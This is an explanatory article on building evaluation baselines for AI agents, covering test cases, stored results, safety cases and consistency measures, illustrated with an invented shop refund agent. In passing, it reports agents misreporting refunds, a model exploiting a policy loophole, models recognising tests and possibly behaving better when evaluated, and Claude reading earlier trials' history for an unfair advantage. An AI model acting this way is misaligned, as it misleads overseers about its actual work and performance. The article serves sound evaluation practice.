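# Safety cases, test suites and stored evaluation results as baselines for changing AI systems

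## What a baseline contains and how it is used

A baseline for an AI system is a stored, versioned record of how the system performed and what its developers claimed about it, which they use to judge its later behaviour. The most complete baselines contain test cases, stored results and a safety case. Test cases describe the tasks on which the developers tried the system, and stored results show how it did on them before release. A safety case is the argument, based on those results and other evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers keep all three under version control, which preserves every saved version of a file with its date and author, so they can recover the tests, results and safety case for any past release.

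AI systems need such records because they change often, sometimes without any action by their owner. A team may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives), add a tool, tighten a safeguard or move to another model. Many applications also run on a model that a different company maintains. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this company may update the model without notice. The configuration that the owner tested then no longer exists. A team with no earlier measurements can do little but guess whether its system has got worse. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual pattern, in which users complain after a change and the team cannot tell a real loss from noise.

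### The basic terms

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling software tools. This one can look up an order, read the shop's returns policy and issue refunds of up to $100. A member of staff handles larger refunds.

A test case is one task with defined inputs and success criteria. In one of the invented shop's test cases, a customer wants $40 back for a kettle that arrived broken, and the agent succeeds if it confirms the customer's identity and refunds exactly that amount. Each attempt at a test case is a trial. A grader is the code, model or person that scores a trial, and a test case can have several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund test for a support agent, code checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund has gone through and that the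 agent verified the customer's identity first. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The conversation is limited to ten turns.

The check on the refund itself matters because an agent can misreport what it did. It may tell the customer that the money is on its way when the payments database has no record of the payment, and a grader that reads only the conversation would score that failure as a success. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the test cases, records the trials and adds up the scores.

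Offline evaluation tests a system under controlled conditions, without real users, while online evaluation measures its behaviour in live use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains that offline tests catch failures developers already know about, while online measurement can find new ones. A team can run thousands of offline trials without harming anyone, but the results give false confidence if the tests do not resemble what customers ask. Online evaluation shows what customers ask, but some of them have already encountered a problem by the time the team detects it, and live conversations rarely come with a known right answer to grade against.

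A regression is a loss of performance or safety that an earlier version had. In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue, step by step, that their system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses nearly the same definition.

### Why one passed test is weak evidence

In ordinary software testing, a programmer writes down an input and the expected output, runs the program and gets a pass or a fail. Two established methods build on this. In test-driven development, programmers write a small test before the code that has to pass it. In behaviour-driven development, they first agree with their clients on scenarios of the form "given this situation, when the user does that, then this should happen", and test against those. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, object that both methods assume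 stable requirements, outputs that are clearly right or wrong, and software that remains reliable once it has passed. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) satisfy none of these assumptions well.

The easiest difficulty to deal with is that outputs vary. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the deterministic behaviour that software tests examine with the probabilistic behaviour of agents, which can succeed at a request and fail at the same request a minute later. Researchers describe this variation using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials and the trials are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts. A customer who asks once for a refund cares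 about the success rate of a single trial, and a shop with thousands of such customers has reason to look at pass^k.

Testers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs are correct, they estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose k of the c correct runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. With five correct runs out of six, the single-try score is 83%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include at least one correct run, while pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

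*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied these measures to 18 current models, using 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, the same five models got a whole family right, meaning all four variants on four runs each, 85.8% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of solving a family at least once and the rate of solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These figures will not carry over to refund requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and they tested single answers without tools. But the results show that even the strongest models of late 2026 can score high on one pass and still be quite inconsistent.

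Open-ended tasks pose a separate problem because the test's author may not foresee every good answer. In a simulated booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and, according to Anthropic, reached a better solution for the customer than the test's author had imagined, but the test counted it as a failure. A shop, however, might not want an agent to exploit loopholes in its refund policy, so the test's author has to specify which kinds of unexpected solutions are acceptable.

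A pass/fail verdict on a single trial is still useful. Xia and colleagues themselves cite the practice of Cognition, a company that builds a coding agent, where evaluators give a binary verdict together with a written critique. But one pass is weak evidence of continued success. A developer can largely fix this by running each test case several times and storing the pass rate. Repetition doesn't help with requests that no test case covers, which turn up only in live use.

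### What evaluators were doing by 2024

Xia and colleagues reviewed how others evaluated agents before proposing their own method. Most of the team worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. In June 2024 they searched academic databases and the open web for material published since 2022. Two of them screened each source independently, with good agreement. They ended with 134 academic sources and 27 practitioner sources (tools, frameworks and platforms).

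Of the academic sources, 125 (93.28%) evaluated agents only before deployment, three evaluated them after deployment and six did so continuously. The practitioner sources were split much more evenly, with 12 evaluating before deployment, 4 after and 11 continuously. Only 39 academic sources (29.10%) reported using evaluation results to improve the system, compared with 22 practitioner sources (81.48%). The other academic sources treated evaluation as a checkpoint that ended once they had run the benchmark and reported the score.

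The contrast probably exaggerates the difference between universities and companies. Many academic papers are written to introduce a benchmark, by researchers who have no deployed product to monitor or improve. The practitioner group is small and consists largely of evaluation tools, whose makers have good reason to describe a cycle of testing and improvement. The 81.48% is therefore a share of published tools and frameworks, and is weak evidence of how many companies work this way. Xia and colleagues also report that 89 academic sources relied on aggregate scores such as overall accuracy, and that 89 tested the model alone without the system around it. The other academic counts in the two classifications (29 and 16) match as well, as do all the practitioner counts, which suggests that the two findings rest on much the same coding and are not independent.

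The searches are also more than two years old. Given these reservations, they support only a fairly modest conclusion, that in mid-2024 the published research offered many ways to score an agent before release but very few worked accounts of what to do with the scores afterwards.

### Four steps around one repository

Xia and colleagues propose a four-step process and a reference architecture, a general plan of a system's parts that each team adapts to its own case. In this architecture, developers keep test cases, safety cases and offline evaluation results in one dedicated repository, where these "serve as performance baselines" for later refinements. A refinement is a change to the prompt, tools, safeguards, architecture or model made in response to evaluation results. Xia and colleagues describe the process and the repository separately, but the inputs and outputs they list for each step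 indicate what has to pass between the two.

Developers begin by making a plan. They gather the users' goals, the legal and ethical requirements, and a first design of the agent, and use these to work out what could go wrong. They rank the scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people affected will tolerate. Xia and colleagues recommend reasoning forward from the design to the harms it might cause, and backward from a harm to the threshold that an early test should enforce. Developers don't need anything from the repository at this stage, at least for a new system. The plan sets the scope and criteria for the later records and may already include a preliminary safety case. The invented shop's draft has one central claim, that the agent will pay out on fewer than 5 in 100 of the refund requests that the shop's policy excludes.

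Developers then assemble the test cases. They choose public benchmarks where suitable ones exist, collect rules and reference material from the field, ask experts for awkward cases, and have language models write more where real data are scarce. From the second round onward, they also use earlier evaluation results from the repository, and they add the new test cases to it. Suppose the invented shop writes 200 test cases. A refund is due in 100 of them, the policy rules out a refund in 60, and in the other 40 the sum exceeds $100 and the agent must hand the customer to a member of staff.

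In the third step developers evaluate the agent, offline and then online. For the offline part they take the test cases out of the repository, run them, and put the results back. Xia and colleagues want graders to look at intermediate work, such as plans, retrieved documents and tool calls, as well as at the final answer, because a final score seldom shows where the agent went wrong. The invented shop runs each of its 200 test cases five times on version 1.0 of the agent and stores this record:

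| Type of test case (invented example) | Test cases | Trials | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due | 100 | 500 | 480 (96%) |
| Refund excluded by policy | 60 | 300 | 294 (98%) |
| Hand over to staff | 40 | 200 | 186 (93%) |
| All | 200 | 1,000 | 960 (96%) |

The 40 failed trials fall in 32 different test cases, so the agent got the other 168 of the 200 (84%) right all five times. It failed six of the 300 trials on excluded requests (2%), each time by paying the customer. This failure rate becomes the main evidence for the claim in the safety case. If the shop later wants a friendlier prompt, it can run the same 200 test cases on the candidate (the changed version, not yet released) and compare the new results with these.

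The repository that Xia and colleagues describe holds offline results, while the monitoring software logs online results, which are measured during live use. Online results affect the repository indirectly, when people see them and change the tests and the safety case in response.

Those changes belong to the last step, analysis and improvement, which draws on both sets of results. Some improvements happen while the agent runs, such as switching to another tool after one fails repeatedly. Others, such as a stricter safeguard or a different model, need redevelopment. The safety case then goes back into the repository with new evidence. If the invented shop's developers found in its logs that customers were sending photographs of receipts, which none of the 200 test cases includes, they would write test cases for that too.

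Baselines are hard to apply to an agent that is adjusted while it runs. The 960 successes describe version 1.0 with a particular prompt and particular tools. If the agent rewrites its own instructions, it is not quite the same system, even though nobody has released a new version. Xia and colleagues warn that too many such adjustments could destabilise an agent's performance, but they do not say how many it takes before the stored results no longer describe the agent. A developer who relies on baselines therefore has good reason to keep these changes few and to log them all.

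### Where the repository sits

The architecture arranges the same work in three layers. The supply chain layer fills the repository and covers everything before deployment: design, data, the choice or training of a model, and the assembly and testing of the complete system. Doing this work early helps because developers commit to criteria and record a result before they have any live performance to excuse.

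The agent layer consists of the running system, with its planning module, memory, tools and safeguards, and the users and data sources it interacts with. It uses the stored test cases and safety cases as references for what the agent should do. The operation layer monitors the running system. Its automatic evaluators score routine cases and pass uncertain or novel ones to people. The layer's findings are added to the repository as new test cases and revised safety cases.

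Keeping the three records together lets a developer trace the connections between them in either direction. When a test case turns out to be faulty, the developer can find the results that depended on it and the claim those results supported. When a claim in the safety case comes under doubt, the developer can trace it back to the results and test cases behind it. This would be possible in principle with separate files in separate departments, but someone would have to keep the links correct by hand. Lee and colleagues, several of whom also work at Data61, have since extended the idea for safety cases, proposing software that updates the safety case after every round of design or testing and a shared registry where oversight bodies could trace its changes between versions.

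Xia and colleagues do not specify what a stored result must contain, how far a new result must fall below it to count as a regression, or who may change the record. These omissions are forgivable in a general plan, but a team that adopts the architecture will have to decide all three.

### The Australian tax assistant

Xia and colleagues tried the four steps on a real project, an assistant that helps Australian tax professionals analyse complicated cases. It retrieves passages from Australian Taxation Office documents and bases its advice on them. The plan emphasised accurate retrieval, answer quality and the protection of personal data, since misleading advice could cost a client money or cause legal trouble. The developers began the test cases with DeepEval, an existing evaluation framework, and then worked with tax professionals and Taxation Office representatives on cases about routine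 questions, complex deductions and cross-border taxation. They had enough real data that they did not need synthetic cases.

Compliance questions often have a yes or no answer, but tax strategy questions have several defensible ones, depending on how much risk the client will accept. The developers therefore chose measures that emphasised whether an answer was relevant to the question and its context. Because the assistant used another company's model, they could test the whole system but not modify the model. In testing, they found redundant retrievals and irrelevant citations. They reworked the retrieval process and adjusted its safeguards to stop sensitive or outdated tax information from leaking into answers.

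The researchers took part mainly before deployment. The project did not include full live deployment or later evaluation, the part of the process that matters most for baselines. Instead, the developers ran a pilot in controlled, simulated environments. So nobody compared live behaviour with the stored offline results, and no live failure led to a new test case or a revised safety case. The published account also gives no scores from before and after the changes to the retrieval process. The trial is decent evidence that a team can follow the planning and testing steps in a specialised field, but it provides no evidence on whether a repository of baselines would have caught a regression.

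### A later attempt to close the loop

Xia and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents*. According to Kang and Wang's summary in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), the new version keeps the three layers, joins them by an "Evaluation Backbone", and organises the approach around six requirements: evaluation across the whole life of the system, a mix of measures beyond aggregate scores, tests of the complete system, tests that adapt, feedback that leads to changes, and meaningful human oversight. Kang and Wang find the architecture still very general, in particular because it does not specify how a stored result should determine what happens to an agent next.

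Their own proposal is a registry in which every agent has a status, from draft through published to retired, that can change only on the basis of stored evidence. To leave the draft stage, an agent needs, among other things, a correctness score of at least 0.90 and a harm rate below 5%. The registry triggers a new evaluation if a published agent goes more than seven days without one. They tried the registry on six agents that answer personnel and compliance questions, using 15 single-question test cases, nine longer conversations and mock data.

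The most instructive result came from an agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model, which scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the threshold of 0.70, but 0.22 in longer conversations. Kang and Wang therefore held it back from publication. It would have passed a baseline made only of single questions. In their first round of tests, the same agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the stated minimum of 0.90, but the registry still recorded a pass. Like the tax assistant, the experiment involved no real users. Kang and Wang tested the seven-day rule by backdating records and simulated the demotion of a published agent. They present the work as a check on the architecture, too small for statistical conclusions.

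## Building a repository of test cases

### What a stored test case contains

A test case in a baseline needs more than a question and a reference answer, because it has to work for years, on future versions of the system and for developers who never met its author.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 165 customer-service test cases that later researchers have used heavily. In one of them, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the shop's rules don't allow both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. The test case contains instructions for a second language model, which plays the customer, and a database that includes her order. It also lists the one change the agent should make to that database and two sums of money the agent must tell her. Code checks whether the final database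 matches the expected one and whether both sums appear in the agent's messages. This check is fast and objective, and it lets the agent word its replies as it likes. Yao and colleagues admit that it is incomplete, because an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the rules and still pass.

A baseline needs some further fields, mostly so that people can later decide what a failure means. This is one record from the invented shop:

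| Field | Content (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-061 |
| Input | A simulated customer asks for $60 back for a desk lamp that arrived cracked |
| Starting state | A test database in which the lamp arrived 12 days ago and a member of staff refunded the $60 by telephone two days ago |
| Success criteria | The agent makes no payment and tells the customer about the earlier refund |
| Graders | Code compares the payments before and after; a language model checks the explanation |
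| Reference solution | A stored conversation that meets both criteria |
| Origin | Live failure of version 1.0 |
| Risk category | Wrongful payment |
| Owner | Refunds team |
| Claim supported | The agent pays out on fewer than 5 in 100 of the refund requests that the policy excludes |

The starting state needs as much care as the input. If the earlier refund were missing from the database, the customer would be entitled to the money and the right answer would be reversed. The reference solution is a known output that passes every grader, which shows that the task is solvable and that the graders work. Harbor, an open-source framework for testing agents, keeps each task's instruction, environment, test script and solution in one directory. Its documentation advises developers to version and maintain tasks like software packages. The versions of the graders and the environment matter too,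 because a change in either can alter a score.

The origin, risk category, owner and claim help whoever finds the test failing two years later decide whether to fix the agent, correct the test or delete it. They aren't used to run the test.

Many test cases are faulty. Anthropic's guide recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and stating everything the grader checks in the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, found that an agent could fail because the tests expected a script at a location the task didn't mention. According to the guide, when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity.

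Strict inspection can remove a large share of test cases. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues began with 315 families of prompts and dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people could solve the original prompt. An audit of the remaining 251 then removed another 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. One bad original prompt was enough to remove a whole family, so the share of bad prompts was lower than the share of families removed. Still, a team that writes 200 test cases and discards none has probably not checked them carefully.

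### Where test cases come from

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change tends to have a large, obvious effect, so a small sample can detect it. Only mature agents need larger and harder sets. Anthropic suggests looking for tasks first in the checks a team already does by hand, then in its bug tracker and support queue.

A system without users has no such failures yet, so its first test cases can come from its written requirements. A rule can supply a case on either side of its boundary. The invented shop can test a refund of exactly $100, which the agent may pay, and one of $101, which it must hand over to staff. Anthropic saw the need for this balance while building web search for its Claude app. Testing only whether a model searches when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team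 also wrote questions that the model should answer from memory. Likewise, the shop needs both kinds of case because an agent that refused every refund would pass all 60 excluded requests but fail all 100 where a refund was due.

Requirements leave out whatever their authors did not foresee, and if only a few tests are derived from them, a system can easily pass by accident. Red Hat, a software company, described an example in *Eval-driven development* (2026). Its developers were building an agent that helps employees replace old laptops, and tested it by hand on a few conversations. They believed a fairly small model with one long prompt would be enough. Automated tests later showed that they had fitted the prompt to those few conversations. Domain experts can fill some of the gaps, since a returns clerk, for example, knows odd situations that no policy document mentions. But experts tend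 to remember hard cases better than common ones, and they may phrase a request more clearly than a customer would.

Failures in live use come with real customers' wording and circumstances, but someone has to notice them. Customers will probably complain if the hypothetical agent wrongly refuses them, but probably won't if it pays them twice, so a suite built from complaints would push the agent towards generosity. OpenAI uses AI judges to search conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its published rules for model behaviour. The judges also found some problems that users did not seem to have noticed.

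Rare failures are another gap. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its method of replaying past conversations with a new model cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To find rarer failures, developers still need red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. A red-teamer might claim to be the shop's manager and order the invented agent to refund $90. Red-teaming finds severe failures before a real attacker does, but the attacks' success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers will meet a problem.

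Models can also recognise synthetic test cases as tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, but nearly 100% of the items in conventional, mostly synthetic test sets. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a baseline made from such items will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

### Test cases written or acted out by models

Language models can generate almost any number of test cases. They can write requests, simulate customers or derive new tests from past failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) takes the last approach, turning explanations of observed failures into executable tests to find other failures with the same cause.

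Simulated customers are convenient for testing an agent whose replies vary, because the customer's side of the conversation cannot be scripted in advance. To check how realistic they are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, showed little uncertainty, and changed course without objecting when the agent made mistakes, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

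Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less uniform error. Their agent did worse with people than with simulated customers on moderately difficult tasks, but better on the hardest ones. Part of this may be an artefact, because they ranked difficulty by success with simulated customers, and the agent could not do worse with people on a task it had failed in all five simulated runs. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the simulation was also a poorer guide.

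If a test case uses a simulated user, the developer should store the simulator's model and instructions with it. The developer should also check the conversations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulated user who leaks information, invents facts or stops early has changed the task, even if the score stays the same.

When a model also writes the success criteria, it may take the system's present behaviour as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this in ordinary software. They took 145 past changes to three open-source projects, planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write regression tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would flag a repair as a regression.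 Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault, and most of the rest had the same result on both versions.

Test generators make this worse because they usually keep only the tests that pass on the current code, so they would have thrown away the few that exposed a fault. These were small faults planted in conventional programs, so the percentages will not carry over to agents. But a model can make the same mistake whenever it infers a test's criterion from what an agent did. Writing the criterion from the policy avoids this.

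### From a live failure to a permanent test

The record for EX-061 began with a failure in live use. In the invented example, a member of the shop's staff refunded a customer $60 by telephone for a lamp, and two days later version 1.0 of the agent issued the same refund again. The shop's accountants then noticed the duplicate payment.

The developers start by reproducing the failure, which is often the hardest step. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, explain that rerunning the agent seldom works because the model's output varies, the tools read data that have since changed, and a retry can take a different path. Their software records the inputs and outputs of each model call, tool call and routing decision. It can later replay some of these steps from the recording and rerun others with new code. The invented shop's developers have no such recording, so they rebuild the situation by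 hand. With an ordinary lamp order in the test database, the agent correctly pays $60. Once they add the telephone refund, it pays wrongly in four of five trials.

They then replace personal data such as the name, address and order number with invented values, but keep the price, dates and sequence of events because the failure depends on them. It is best to do this before anything enters the repository, because version control would preserve the original even after someone deleted it. Chronicle redacts data as it records it, for much the same reason.

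Next, the developers write the success criteria. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for improving small models after release, adds a failure to its test set only if the behaviour is confirmed as wrong and comes with a corrected output. In EX-061, the agent should have paid nothing and told the customer about the earlier refund. Refusing whenever an order already has a refund would satisfy this case, but it would wrong a customer who bought two lamps, both cracked, and was refunded for only one. The developers therefore write a companion case in which the second refund is due.

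The developers repair the refund tool so that it compares the total already refunded for each item with the item's price. They then run EX-061 on both versions. Version 1.0 fails four of five trials and the repaired version passes all five. If the failure rate were still 80%, the probability of five passes in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the original failure had occurred in only one trial in five, an ineffective repair would still pass all five trials 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The developers would need 14 passes in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

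Running each test on both the faulty and the repaired code also exposes tests that give the same result for both. Chawla and Koul tried their method on six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount was taken from the order number. Their tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code every time. A comparison method that replayed every step from the recording failed both versions because the repaired tool never ran. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models, so the trial mainly confirms that the mechanism works. It also showed how little a single recording covers. No test built from those recordings could detect 110 of 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, for example because the alterations affected code that the recorded input never reached.

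Finally, the developers add both cases to the repository and record their owner and the claim they relate to. Anthropic's course material for developers assigns this job to the team that owned the incident. It also suggests tracking how long it takes to turn an incident into a permanent test.

The invented shop now has 202 test cases: 101 where a refund is due, 61 that the policy excludes and 40 for staff. The stored record for version 1.0 still covers only the original 200, so comparisons with it should use those. Adding EX-061 to the old totals would raise the failure rate on excluded requests from 2% (6 of 300 trials) to 3.3% (10 of 305), even though version 1.0 has not changed. The shop added the case because the agent failed it. Recording its origin lets the shop report such cases separately, so that collecting failures doesn't make the agent look worse.

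### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic's guide divides test cases into two suites. A capability suite measures what an agent can do, and its pass rate should start low so that the team has something to improve. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it used to do, and its pass rate should be nearly 100%. Cases move from the first suite to the second as the agent masters them. If the invented shop wanted its agent to read photographed receipts, which version 1.0 cannot do, the cases for this would start in the capability suite with a pass rate near zero. After a few rounds of work they would "graduate", in the guide's term, to the regression suite, where the team would treat any failure as a warning.

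The guide does not say how many passes a case needs before it moves. In the invented shop's record, 168 of the original 200 cases passed all five trials, which makes them candidates. Some of these are probably less reliable than they seem, because a case with a true success rate of 90% passes all five trials 59% of the time. A few will fail on the next run even if nobody changes anything. The shop can guard against this by rerunning the candidates and promoting only those that pass the new trials too.

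The agent succeeded in an average of 75% of trials on the other 32 cases. Leaving these cases out of the regression suite affects how developers read a failure, but the safety case's evidence must still include them, because the claim about wrongful payments concerns all excluded requests, including those that the agent handles badly.

A regression suite also needs cases the system ordinarily gets right, or it will only check for past failures. *Pioneer Agent* draws its regression cases from outputs that judges or people have marked as correct, spread across the types of task the model does well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite of core tasks and previously observed failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the method of ranking retrieved documents or a large part of the documents changes.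 Answers may be worded differently after the change as long as they still satisfy the same constraints.

Anthropic's course material shows why even a small edit should prompt a run of the test suite. In its example, an insurer's instructions tell a coding agent not to log the contents of responses from the claims system. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file, reasoning that another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including an unmarked free-text field with a customer's telephone number. The insurer's policy script misses this, but a separate check in the stored test case catches it, and the line is restored before the change takes effect.

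### Measuring consistency

A regression suite that should pass "nearly always" calls for a measure of repeated success. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the two measures introduced earlier are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At the 75% per trial of the earlier example, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, against 42% for pass^3. Developers do not know p, so they use the counting estimates described earlier. For one test case with c successes in n trials, Yao and colleagues write them as follows, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n:

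pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k is the average of the scores for all test cases. With five trials and k = 5, a case scores above zero only if it passes every trial, so the invented shop's pass^5 is 84%, the share of its cases that passed all five.

Raising the overall success rate to the power k, without looking at test cases separately, can give a poor estimate of pass^k. For the invented shop it gives 0.96⁵, or about 82%, which happens to be close. In the *τ-bench* experiments of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on retail tasks, so this method would put its pass^8 at 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, because the model handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which the overall average doesn't show.

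Repeating one prompt cannot show whether a small change of wording would make the agent fail, so Kelly and colleagues wrote families of variants that renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout of a picture while keeping the task the same. A model had to succeed on all 16 runs to get a family right, which widened small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

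On average, about half of what models lost on the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right on only some runs. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model, had failures on just one of the four prompts. The model answered the other three correctly on every run, so a test case that used one of those wordings would have missed the failure. Ordinary rewordings will cause failures less often than these, which Kelly and colleagues selected for their difficulty.

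Even so, variants look like a good use of a limited number of trials. The invented shop spent 300 trials on 60 excluded requests, running each wording five times. If it added a second wording of every request, it could run each of the 120 prompts two or three times in about the same number of trials. Its estimate for each wording would be rougher, but it would have a better chance of finding a wording that makes the agent pay.

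## Recording a result so that it can be compared later

If the hypothetical shop stored only the total of 960 successes in 1,000 trials, nobody could tell a year later whether a different result came from a change in the agent or just a change in the test.

### Why a score does not belong to a model alone

To look up an order or pay a refund, a language model needs a program that passes it the customer's message, carries out the tool calls it requests and returns the results. Anthropic calls this program the agent harness, or scaffold, as distinct from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests. Its guide points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software.

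CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research by running its code, provides an extreme example. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One of the company's researchers then found several faults in the test. The grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved random processes whose results no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The guide does not separate the effects of the repairs and the scaffold, but a developer who had stored only the model's name and "42%" would have had a very misleading baseline.

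Grading faults can also favour the wrong model. Some tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

### What to store with a score

The following table lists what a result record needs, using the invented shop's record for version 1.0 as an example. A model snapshot is one fixed, usually dated, version of a model. Reasoning effort is how much the model works through a problem before it replies, and temperature is a sampling setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A judge model is a language model used as a grader. An environment image is a saved copy of the operating system, software packages and data that the agent works with.

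| Item | Content (invented example) | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The hosted model's snapshot of 12 January 2026 | The shop cannot tell its own changes from the provider's |
| System prompt | Full text, revision 14 | Nobody can rebuild the agent or find the line that someone deleted |
| Tools | Order lookup, returns policy and refund tool, with code versions | A repaired refund tool looks like a better model |
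| Agent software | The program that calls the model, with its limit of 20 turns | A lower turn limit looks like a less capable model |
| Reasoning effort and sampling | Medium effort, temperature 0.6 | A cheaper setting looks like a regression |
| Test suite | Version 1, 200 test cases, with the simulated customer's model and instructions | Old and new totals cover different tasks |
| Graders | Payment check, version 1; the judge model's snapshot and instructions | A stricter judge looks like a worse agent |
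| Environment image | Saved copy, including the test database | A package update breaks tasks that used to work |
| Compute limits | 2 GB of memory guaranteed, 6 GB maximum; five minutes per trial | Crashes and timeouts count as the agent's mistakes |
| Trials | Five per test case, each scored separately | Nobody can judge the score's uncertainty or calculate pass^5 |
| Transcripts and final states | 1,000 conversations with tool calls; the payments database after each | Nobody can regrade the trials or find out why one failed |
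| Date and time | 2 February 2026, 09:00 to 11:30 | Nobody can match an odd result to an outage or a model update |

The record should include the number of trials, partly because chance also affects scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on one set of coding tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run.

Transcripts take up the most space, but even a team short of storage should keep them, because it can use them to recalculate scores and has no way to recover them once they are deleted. The team also has to store the final state, since a new grader will need to check the payments. Transcripts can also show when one trial has contaminated another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Starting every trial from the same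 clean environment image prevents this.

Software can fill in much of the record automatically. EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform from Red Hat, stores each run with the model version, the benchmark collection version, the hardware and the environment. The record can be very detailed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes its prompts, turn limits and temperatures, and says it retries a failed model call up to 30 times. For one of its office-work tests, it also lists the exact version of each of the hundreds of software packages in the environment. A small team can get the same information by saving the environment image.

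### How computing resources move scores

Memory limits are easier to overlook than prompts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began with a mismatch between the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and the scores Anthropic got on its own server cluster. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

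Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers guaranteed that amount but stopped a task the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed the amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six resource settings. The strictest held each task to the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within noise because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, yet success rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 of those points, so the agent must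 have gained the rest by using approaches that the tighter limits ruled out. The success rate was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest.

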